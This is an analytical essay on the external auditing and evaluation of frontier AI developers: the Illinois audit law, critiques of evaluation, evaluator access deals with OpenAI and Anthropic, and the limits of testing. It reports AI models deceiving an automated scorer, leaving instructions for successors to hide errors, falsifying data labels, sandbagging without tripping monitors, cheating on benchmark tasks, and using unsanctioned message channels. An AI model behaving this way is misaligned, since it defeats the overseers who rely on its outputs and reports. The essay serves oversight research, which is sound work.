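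Each company must also hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes, but the company may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no copies. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

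According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, the Illinois law was the first in America to require annual outside audits of large frontier developers. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and penalties are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The cap for a first violation is about what an AAL-2 audit might cost, so a large company may fear a public finding more than the fine.

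The Illinois audit is seriously limited because each company writes the framework it has to follow. Suppose one company promises to withhold any model that gives expert-level help with biological weapons, and another promises to release such a model with a filter. If both keep their promises, both can pass. A company can also weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law would not have prevented Anthropic from moving away from unilateral pauses in 2026, though it would have required Anthropic to explain the change publicly.

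Illinois therefore adopts part of what Brundage and his co-authors want. The audit covers company procedures, including those for models in internal use, and auditors get legal access to internal documents. But the Act sets no level of assurance and does not require auditors to test models themselves. An auditor might confirm that a company ran every test it promised without learning whether those tests were any good.

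The Act also requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, but it defines those incidents narrowly. The Hugging Face attack caused no known deaths or injuries, so it would probably have counted only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI could have argued that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer during a test.

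Most other laws require less outside checking. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York's RAISE Act and parts of the EU's AI Act generally require developers to assess their own risks and disclose how they manage them. The California and New York laws have no audit requirement like the one in Illinois.

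California has also considered bills on who audits and certifies AI. A 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency. A 2025 version of SB 813 provided for state-designated private bodies to certify AI models.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives outsiders a larger role. Companies that sign it agree to bring in independent evaluators for models that pose systemic risks, with exceptions such as when no qualified evaluator is available. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must still show by other means that it complies with the AI Act. According to Brundage and colleagues, the code fully covers misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, while the California and New York laws cover the first two only in part.

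The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, and no court can make the six companies keep their pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

### The case against evaluation

Gabriel Alfour thinks better audits would not solve the problem. He co-founded the AI safety start-up Conjecture and advises ControlAI, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking. ControlAI drafted the British bill to ban superintelligence. In *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay posted on LessWrong in early 2026, Alfour argues that the work of METR, Apollo and the UK institute is harmful, should receive no further investment and should perhaps stop.

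Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, proposes talking to legislators directly about extinction instead. He argues that most policymakers have never heard of this risk or of what it would take to prevent superintelligence. He thinks policy organisations worry too much about looking respectable and mistake persuasion for the main obstacle.

He argues that evaluators depend on laws that do not exist and draw effort away from passing such laws. He also argues that they leave the public to prove that AI is dangerous, when companies should have to prove that it is safe, and that they are too close to the companies to be independent.

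### Whether evaluation is useless without a ban

Alfour begins with Apollo's own 2023 assumptions that the law would require outside audits and action on bad results. He replies that "there is no such regulation" and concludes that evaluations are worth little until governments ban dangerous capabilities. As far as he knows, no external evaluation has ever forced a company to do anything.

A commenter on *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* objected that regulations do exist, listing laws in the EU, New York, Texas, California and South Korea. The objection is correct, and it became stronger when Illinois required annual audits, which meets Apollo's first assumption for the largest developers from 2028. But Apollo's second assumption matters more to Alfour's argument, and the objection does little to address it. Illinois can punish a company that breaks its own framework, but the Act does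 not specify which test result must stop a release.

The same commenter believed that evaluators had often been instrumental in getting these laws passed, but gave no example. There is some indirect evidence for this. METR prototyped policies that link safeguards to measured capabilities, and Illinois now requires large developers to publish frameworks with capability thresholds and safeguards. Legislators probably found this easier because companies already had such policies. However, the resemblance does not show that METR caused the law, and the law omits the promise to pause that made the original idea attractive.

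Evaluation can also be useful without a ban, contrary to what Alfour suggests. Companies have fixed flaws that METR and the government institutes found, though no law required them to. *Evaluation as a cooperation enabling tool* more accurately describes evaluation as "much less useful on its own" and most useful in combination with other tools, such as commitments, penalties, subsidies and reputation. A ban would be a very strong addition, but a company also has a reason to improve if a customer refuses to buy from it because of a bad report.

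It is harder to settle whether evaluators take effort away from regulation. One reply to Alfour was that evaluation makes laws easier to pass, because legislators can require companies to use organisations that already exist. Another commenter called it a chicken-and-egg problem, because legislators struggle to write a rule when nobody knows how to carry it out. They could instead create a powerful agency and let it work out the details, but that takes more political will, and the agency might become slow and ineffective.

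This argument works for laws that require audits. Illinois, for example, requires auditors to have demonstrated competence, which would be hard if nobody had practised. The argument is less convincing for the law Alfour wants, because a government could ban training runs above a certain size by monitoring computing power, without knowing how to measure a model's tendency to deceive. Established practice can also lead to weaker laws, since legislatures may copy any weak terms that evaluators accept now. Brundage and colleagues expect early norms about access and disclosure to shape what later regulation can realistically require.

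Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy* calls evaluations "a relatively inoffensive policy platform". They seem scientifically neutral, most political groups can accept them, and they place little burden on industry if the requirements are modest. This helps explain why politicians support them, but it also makes Alfour's worry more plausible, since a politician could back evaluation to avoid a harder vote on restrictions. Neither side has shown what the money and staff spent on evaluation would otherwise have achieved. Alfour suggests that evaluators have reasons to side with companies against regulation, but he gives no example of one doing so.

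### Who should have to prove what

Alfour's second claim is that when nobody knows whether a system is safe, companies should have to prove "beyond a shadow of doubt" that their research will not kill everyone. He points out that leading AI experts warned of extinction in 2023 and still disagree widely about how likely it is, when it might happen and how to prevent it. He thinks this disagreement is itself a reason to stop, whereas evaluators let companies continue until somebody shows that a particular system is dangerous.

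In a simplified example with invented numbers, companies want to release 100 models, 10 of which are dangerous. Outside testers can prove that 6 of the 10 dangerous models are dangerous, and they never wrongly flag a safe one. Companies can make a convincing safety argument for half of the 90 safe models and, by mistake, for one dangerous model.

| Rule | Safe models released | Dangerous models released |
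|---|---|---|
| Release unless outsiders prove danger | 90 | 4 |
| Release only if the company proves safety | 45 | 1 |

The second rule prevents three dangerous releases and holds back 45 safe models, or 15 for each dangerous release prevented. If a dangerous release means a costly data breach, the second rule may not be worth it. If it could mean extinction, almost anyone would accept holding back the safe models. People who agree about how well the tests work may therefore disagree about the rule, because they have different views of how bad the worst outcome is and how likely a dangerous model is to cause it.

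One commenter replied that in common-law countries the burden already falls on the public, because a company may do anything the law does not forbid and people who want restrictions must first persuade legislators. The commenter compared AI regulation with American drug regulation, which grew over decades before companies had to prove in advance that a new drug was safe and effective.

This reply is right about how laws come about, and it shows that evaluators did not move the burden of proof away from companies, which never had it. But it doesn't address what Alfour thinks the law should require. Campaigners may have to prove to a legislature that AI needs regulating, but the resulting law can still require each company to prove that its own system is safe, as drug companies now have to do for their drugs.

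The history of drug regulation is not very reassuring either. The United States made approval before sale compulsory after a medicine called sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937, as Brundage and colleagues recount, and the thalidomide disaster later led it to require evidence that drugs work. If AI regulation comes only after a similar disaster, it may be too late. Aviation is a more hopeful precedent. Industry leaders championed the 1926 law that introduced some federal certification because they thought aircraft could not reach their commercial potential without federal safety standards.

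Some evaluators already ask companies to make a positive case for safety. Researchers from Apollo, METR and the UK institute helped develop safety cases, and METR reviews companies' own risk reports. Alfour overlooks this when he writes as though evaluators only look for dangerous capabilities. His criticism still applies to what happens after a company makes its case, because it can usually release the model even if its argument fails.

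The UK institute says that nobody can yet certify a model as safe, so a law that applied the "shadow of doubt" standard would for now work as a ban. Alfour would probably welcome this, since he wants to prohibit superintelligence. His critic was "deeply sympathetic" to a pause but thought it had little chance of passing, and preferred to prepare for a strong regulator. Alfour has the better argument about how to treat a risk of extinction, but he does not show that his standard is politically achievable.

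A legislature could also take a middle course, letting companies release ordinary models freely but requiring a safety case, checked by outsiders, once a model passes a dangerous threshold. That would put the burden on companies where the stakes are highest. Illinois requires companies to set thresholds but lets them decide where to set them and how strong the safeguards must be.

### Dependence and false reassurance

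Alfour's third claim is that companies control evaluators' access, and that the two share staff, friends and career prospects. He says insiders have told him they cannot criticise companies publicly without losing access. Several readers thought he put too much weight on personal connections. They argued that most experts in a small field will have worked for a developer, and that critics should judge evaluators by what they do rather than whom they know.

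That reply answers accusations based only on friendship or a former job. It doesn't address the problem of access, and the commenter who made it agreed that fear of losing access was a much better criticism. Illinois deals with part of the problem by giving auditors a legal right to documents and by banning financial interests between the auditor and the company, as well as payment that depends on the result. But the company still chooses and pays its auditor, and an auditor that wants to be hired again may prefer not to be too critical.

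Another commenter on *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argued that even honest and independent evaluators, who see their work as cooperative because they only explain facts, could do harm. Someone who knows little about AI may stop worrying after hearing that a certain model "can't cause catastrophe" yet, and later wish they had been warned more forcefully. The commenter concluded that it may be kinder to selectively share information that makes people take AI seriously, but did not consider this a solid basis for decisions.

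The worry is reasonable, because "not yet" can easily become "no" when other people repeat it. But selective reporting would be a bad remedy, because an official who discovered that an evaluator had hidden reassuring results would have good reason to discount its next warning. Neutral reporting also doesn't always reassure people. METR's account of the Hugging Face attack and the UK institute's letter to Burnham both made AI look more dangerous.

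A better remedy is for evaluators to state how long a reassuring result is likely to hold and what the test could not detect. Brundage and colleagues warn that an AAL-1 conclusion holds only briefly and provides little information about the company as a whole. If they put these limits next to the main result, a minister would be less likely to mistake a three-week test of one model for a judgment about the next one.

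## What evaluators may see and what they may publish

Evaluators can tell readers what their work might have missed only if they know what the company withheld and are free to mention it. A contract usually determines both. Until the autumn of 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested models remotely under ordinary confidentiality agreements. That September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let some evaluators work inside their companies with roughly the same access as an employee. The agreements that followed differ so much that critics accuse OpenAI of breaking its promise.

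Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide access into three parts: the model, information about it, and time. A team that can inspect everything for two days may learn less than one that can inspect less but has two months. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it does not define the term, which leaves each company and evaluator to negotiate the details.

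### What each level of access can establish

With the lowest level of access, evaluators can do only what any customer can, which is send questions to a released model and read its answers. This is enough to prove that a danger is within the public's reach, for example if the model explains how to culture a deadly pathogen. A refusal is harder to interpret, because the model may not know the answer, it may have been trained to decline, or a separate filter may have blocked the reply. The cause matters because an attacker who can defeat the filter could get the answer if nothing else was blocking it.

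An evaluator can measure a model's underlying abilities by testing a version without safety filters. The result shows roughly what someone who stole the model's weights could get from it. The evaluator also needs the ordinary version, because comparing the two shows how much the filters help.

The raw chain of thought can show why a model did something. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, it showed that agents recognised their actions as unethical. But this evidence is reliable only if the developer has not taught the model to make its reasoning look innocent. METR counts it as a good sign that OpenAI does not penalise models during training for what they write in their chain of thought. An evaluator who sees only the finished model cannot check this and has to rely on what the company says.

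An evaluator with all of this may still only be able to type questions and read the answers. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue that this "black-box" testing cannot support a rigorous audit. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible questions, and they can learn little from the answers about what caused them. With "white-box" access to the weights and internal calculations, an auditor can work out how a small change to a question would alter the answer, and so find failures much faster than by guessing. The auditor can also train the model further to bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed. Casper and colleagues also recommend "outside-the-box" access to the code, data, documents and internal test results from the model's development.

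Evidence from training can show how a behaviour arose. An evaluator can question a series of checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, to find out when the model began to deceive, and can examine the rewards from that period to find out what may have encouraged it. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol began during training to leave instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user. Learning this required reading material from the training run.

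Finally, internal documents and staff can show how the company handles its models, including whether it follows its own procedures. For its 2025 review of Anthropic's first sabotage report, METR says it received the unredacted report and a draft critique by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team. The critique was especially useful because METR could learn from it where people inside the company had doubts. For its later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. Staff can also mention things that an outsider would not know to ask about. But documents and interviews do not replace tests, because employees may be wrong about their own model.

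### The terms before embedding

METR tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023 but then seemed to have no special access for some time, according to *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch. The post corrected a common belief that METR had standing arrangements to test models before release.

Some of the difficulty was practical. Anthropic said that working with METR had required significant scientific and engineering support from its own staff. A commenter on *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* who seems to have been involved said that Anthropic was overhauling the systems that run its models, which made it hard to keep one available to outsiders with the right access controls. Both organisations were also growing fast and kept changing their points of contact. The commenter proposed that if at least ten people at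 a developer can use a model, at least one person at METR must be able to use it too. This would have tied METR's access to the company's own use of a model rather than to its release date, and so would have covered internal deployment two years before the embedded agreements.

By June 2026, when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, its access had improved considerably. OpenAI supplied the final model, the version without filters, the raw chain of thought, and a guide to setting up the software that lets the model act as an agent. OpenAI also updated some of the answers it had given for the Frontier Risk Report. METR still worked remotely, and it says an evaluation of this kind cannot establish whether a well-behaved model has simply learned to evade the company's monitors, because that requires deep access to internal systems.

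The publication terms were much weaker. METR worked under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its text. METR says it had an informal understanding that the teams would check only for confidential information, and that it changed no conclusions or tone because of their review. METR could freely publish anything based only on information that was public by then. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

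METR's account is probably accurate, since it otherwise had little reason to add such an unflattering footnote. But the arrangement depended on goodwill. If OpenAI had blocked an alarming conclusion, the public might have read a milder report or none, and METR might not have been able to explain why.

A month earlier, METR had published the Frontier Risk Report on better terms, since the companies could not veto its text. METR also stated in the report that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement is valuable because readers learn whether the missing passages matter without seeing them.

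OpenAI tried giving evaluators closer access when METR and Redwood tested its monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. Reuters reports that the two researchers could examine internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site and issued them devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report on the weaknesses the researchers found, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose those redactions, though they expected more transparency in future work. The researchers saw much more than METR had in June, but readers could not tell from the summary how much was missing.

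### The September pledges and Anthropic's agreement

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedded outside evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day that OpenAI would do the same. He said evaluators would get "employee-like access".

Neither promise settled what evaluators could publish. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over publication because they feared leaks of trade secrets, though a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. On 14 October METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, allow timely publication of assessments, and disclose any redactions and limits on access.

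Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can question these in public as long as it doesn't reveal the withheld information.

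This is the top of three planned tiers.

| Anthropic's tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; evaluators can publicly challenge redactions |
| Third | Employee-like | Similar to the second tier |

SecureBio is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, and was in talks with others, including Hugging Face.

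Most of Anthropic's outside evaluators may therefore still need its permission to publish, depending on how many it moves up. But METR's terms with Anthropic are clearly better than those in its June agreement with OpenAI. METR can complain publicly if Anthropic removes a passage for a bad reason, which gives Anthropic an incentive to redact sparingly.

The exclusions could still affect METR's conclusions. Without customer data, METR may miss problems that appear mainly in ordinary use. The ban on seeing a model's architecture, its basic design, could matter more. METR's argument in the Frontier Risk Report relied partly on the companies' models being unable to reason at length without writing the reasoning down. A new architecture could change that, and an evaluator who could not see it would have to detect the change from the model's behaviour or rely on what the company says.

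### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI promised them "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. Each organisation gets only what OpenAI considers necessary for its task. The table compares these agreements with Anthropic's and draws on Reuters, the parts of OpenAI's announcement that thezvi reproduces, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

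| Agreement | Task and staff or duration | Main access | Main limits | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices; six people | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's risk assessment teams have | No customer data, legally privileged information or architecture | No veto; METR can publicly question redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four claims about subversion; six people for four months | Selected models, checkpoints, code, training data, rewards and monitoring records | Only agreed claims, models and periods; only authorised staff | Two reports; OpenAI can redact evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
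| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | One training run in the first phase | OpenAI says its assessors can publish their findings |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests; six weeks from early December | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected tests, many transcripts, safety-case documents | OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on requests for more access | Transluce controls the text, but OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |
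| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | "Deep access", in Goodfire's words, to models and systems | Goodfire has not defined "deep access" | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will publish some |

OpenAI selected the reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its responses, but METR can choose what to look for in it and design its own experiments. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this is less than the broad survey of misalignment METR proposed in October. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR said then that independent researchers would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including the training code, as an employee studying similar questions.

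Transluce can use its own tests and software on the models it receives. It will publish what further access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. If it disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can go to the company's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee, which sits above OpenAI's management, will also receive the complete report, including any findings about internal-only models that the public will not see. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment, lasting about eight weeks, in early 2027.

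### Apollo's four claims and the attestation rule

Apollo will look for attempts by a model to undermine the methods that keep it, or the models that come after it, aligned and under control. It calls such attempts subversion. It will assess four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not elicit subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
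4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

One of Apollo's reports will cover the first claim and the other the rest. In both, Apollo will explain which questions it could not assess. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, Apollo Research (2026) calls its right to describe the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the pilot.

OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold data merely because it might make the company look bad. Apollo can discuss confidential matters only with employees OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest whom to authorise. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, Boise State Public Radio reports. Apollo works on OpenAI's equipment, and every formal conversation must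 be recorded.

Apollo also cannot publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can publish that finding. But the logs may fall outside the agreed period, or OpenAI may consider them too sensitive to share. Apollo would then need OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declined, readers would learn that OpenAI had refused to attest to something relevant to the third claim, but they might not learn what it was.

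There is a reasonable case for the rule, because employees can be mistaken and a company should have a chance to correct a rumour before an evaluator publishes it. But the rule gives OpenAI the most control over information that exists only in employees' heads, and getting that information is the main reason to interview them. It may also discourage employees from reporting something embarrassing, because they would have to speak on the record to a visitor. METR had asked for private interviews in October, presumably for a similar reason.

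### Does this meet Altman's pledge?

OpenAI defends the access as deep, relevant and likely to grow. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, says the company is giving assessors some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most for the safety claims under review. A spokesperson told NPR that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. She added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. OpenAI says the agreements support its commitments under the White House accord. Its announcement did not mention Altman's pledge, according to thezvi, who considers the omission a sign that OpenAI is retreating from it.

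Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work, and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees at all. She thinks someone who can discuss company business only with approved colleagues is not much like an employee. thezvi adds that the engagements are short and that no assessor checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Nathan Calvin, another critic thezvi quotes, finds METR's task extremely narrow but thinks the collaborations are reasonable if they lead to broader ones.

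Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, all closely involved with METR's Hugging Face report, are harsher. According to thezvi's summary of their statements, they see the announcement as a retreat from the pledge and think the terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls that in the week he left, external auditors were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access and scope. He says he asked colleagues why these negotiations were happening when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

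Balesni saw the negotiations he describes, though former employees in a dispute with a company may judge it harshly. Transluce, which has no such dispute and wants to continue the work, says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo Research argued in September that meaningful external testing requires access equivalent to an employee's, and it now calls its own pilot a first step towards broader rights.

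The critics are right that the November terms do not give employee-like access in any ordinary sense. But the phrase is vague, since most employees of a large company cannot see everything either. Anthropic made it more definite by comparing METR's access to that of a particular team. OpenAI could do the same, for example by letting Apollo see whatever OpenAI's researchers who study scheming can see, and listing the exceptions.

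### The December dispute with Apollo

The disagreement spread to one of the assessors in early December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI was not giving its evaluators the access it had committed to. He said OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's whole scope as part of training one model. Outside experts told TechCrunch that this would prevent Apollo from credibly judging whether OpenAI's systems pursue their developers' aims, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026).

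Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access the company planned to give. He was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while talks were continuing. Chen said the evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, its transcripts, the monitors and staff, and that Apollo could request more. Neither side publicly named a request that OpenAI had refused, and OpenAI did not specify which part of Meinke's statement was wrong.

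The November terms left room for this dispute. They promised Apollo "selected" models and checkpoints, and OpenAI may have meant to start with one run and add others later. Apollo had announced that it would assess training, evaluations and internal deployment, so it may have expected evidence on all three from the beginning.

Apollo's four claims require different evidence. One stage of training could reveal an incentive for subversion, but Apollo would have to examine the other stages to say that training contained none. It can test whether red-teaming elicits subversion if it can question the models freely. The third claim concerns internal use, which a training run contains no record of. For the fourth claim, Apollo needs raw reasoning and working monitors, preferably for several models, since a model with different training might reason less openly.

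If Meinke's description is accurate, Apollo could still discover a serious problem, but it could not honestly give a reassuring answer on the first claim, or on the third unless the monitoring records Chen mentioned also cover internal use. Nightingale similarly wrote in a memo that the access was insufficient and that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) also reports this possibility.

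### Why the companies set limits

The most obvious reason for limiting access is commercial, since some of the evidence evaluators most need is also what competitors most want. For example, Apollo could use the rewards from OpenAI's training to learn whether the company encourages deception, but a rival could use them to learn how to train a better model. A person familiar with past dealings between evaluators and companies told Reuters that this overlap leads to disputes and redactions.

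METR works with several competing developers, so the companies also worry that an evaluator could carry secrets from one to another. METR therefore gives each unreleased model a codename, such as "playful-panda", and its staff avoid naming the developer even when everyone in the conversation knows which company it is. For each evaluation, METR also makes a secret copy of its code that only people on that project can open, according to *How we protect confidential information* (2026). These measures suit remote testing, but they help less when someone has spent months inside a company, because that person will still know what they learned about how it trains its models when they visit the next developer.

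Hackers are another concern. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive in either case. A small nonprofit that held the secrets of several leading developers would attract hackers, which is a good reason to keep that material on the developers' own machines.

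But working on those machines makes it harder for evaluators to keep their own tests secret. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) considers using cryptography and special hardware to protect both sides. For example, a secure chip might run an evaluator's questions on a developer's model without showing the questions to the developer or the model to the evaluator. Such methods would suit automated tests better than interviews or a search through internal documents. In 2024, Casper, Ezell and colleagues proposed on-site work under physical and legal safeguards, and OpenAI and Anthropic have now adopted much of this approach.

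These reasons justify some of the limits better than others. A company can fairly remove a training recipe from a public report and require evaluators to use its laptops. Security does not justify making evaluators who already have sensitive code get approval to talk to an ordinary employee, though OpenAI may fear that staff will volunteer secrets unrelated to the assessment. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to judge. Such results might show competitors how far ahead OpenAI is, but Apollo and METR expect some of the worst risks to appear first in internal models. OpenAI could let Transluce publish the finding without the model's name or test scores.

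### What the pilots' reports would have to show

By early December, nobody had announced a date for Apollo's final report, and Transluce was starting its six weeks. Their reports should make the access easier to judge if they cover how the evaluators worked as well as their findings.

Readers will need to know what the evaluators asked for, what OpenAI refused and which conclusions were weaker as a result. Transluce has promised to report this, and Apollo has the right to publish much of it. A refusal would be most serious if it left Apollo unable to reach a conclusion on one of its four claims. In Apollo's case, readers would also want to know how many times OpenAI declined to attest to an employee's statement.

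The reports should also state how much of the relevant activity the evaluators saw and who chose it. As an invented example, suppose that one in every 1,000 transcripts contains an attempt at subversion. If Apollo reads 1,000 transcripts at random, its chance of seeing no such attempt is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. With 3,000 transcripts, the chance falls to about 5%. These figures don't apply if OpenAI picks the transcripts, because the selection may leave out the worst cases even if nobody intends it to. And even with a perfect sample from one training run, Apollo could not draw conclusions about other runs.

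Evaluators with too little access would find no subversion even if it existed, so finding none would not prove that their access was sufficient. Better evidence would be their finding a problem that OpenAI had missed, in material it had not specially selected. They could also test the access terms against a failure that OpenAI already knows about, such as the unsanctioned message boards its agents had used in training since May. If Apollo or METR could not have discovered this from the runs, records and people now open to them, the access is too narrow to detect the kind of failure that prompted the September pledges.

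METR is working at both companies, which allows a further comparison. If its reports on Anthropic repeatedly depend on internal messages, chance conversations or records from several models, none of which it can use at OpenAI, that would be strong evidence that OpenAI's limits keep evaluators from seeing important risks. If METR could reach equally firm conclusions about OpenAI from one training run, critics of those limits would have to explain why evaluators need the additional access.

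## How much the tests can detect

Access determines what evaluators can examine, but they still have to infer how a model will behave elsewhere. They can infer this much more confidently after finding a danger than after failing to find one. A model that breaks into a practice network once clearly has the ability, but one that fails fifty times may lack the skill or may have been given poor tools, too little time or the wrong instructions. A capability evaluation therefore gives a lower bound on what a model can do, while a propensity evaluation samples its behaviour in situations the testers thought of.

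Short deadlines weaken both kinds of evidence. NPR reports that SecureBio had four business days to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026. The AEF-1 standard says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

Even a large sample can miss rare behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulated research task in which Apollo caught Astra falsifying data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. At that rate, a test of 100 runs would miss the behaviour about 84% of the time, and a test of 1,000 runs would miss it about 18% of the time. The older GPT-5.6 Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs, so a small test was enough to catch it. Astra's failures are harder to find because they are much rarer, but a million similar tasks would still produce about 1,700 of them.

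A model might also hide its abilities. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform, the model could do so without alerting monitors designed to detect deliberate underperformance. This makes a low score less reassuring, although it doesn't show that Astra would underperform without instructions. Underestimated capabilities most undermine the UK institute's plan to tie precautions to capability thresholds, because ministers may be less cautious about a model that only appeared to stay below a threshold.

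Test scores can also exaggerate a model's usefulness. METR's *Notes* summarises a study of code changes that recent AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automated tests.

### METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR tried to calculate GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon. The result depended mostly on how METR treated cheating. METR considers a model to be cheating when it improves its score by exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol obtained information about the hidden tests that would grade its work. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had run with the same agent software.

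| How METR counts runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

Counting a cheating run as a failure underestimates a model that could have done the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with a skill it never demonstrated. Dropping these runs leaves METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

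METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models in software and research, and that it would not enable fully automated AI research. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but METR had to trust OpenAI's figures and assume that Sol followed the trend, both of which an independent measurement is supposed to test.

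Cheating was so disruptive partly because METR has few long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in its current suite, introduced in January 2026, would take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest, because timing long tasks is expensive when skilled people have to spend days on each one. Doubling the number of long tasks lowered the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the new suite "nearly saturated", and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

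The choice of tasks also affects the trend. With the new suite, METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, though neither model had changed. The estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Both suites show fast growth, but a government planning around a particular date should allow for a wide margin of error.

This problem weakens METR's theory of change most, because METR's best-known source of early warnings has become unreliable just as models approach tasks that take people a week.

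### Models that recognise a test

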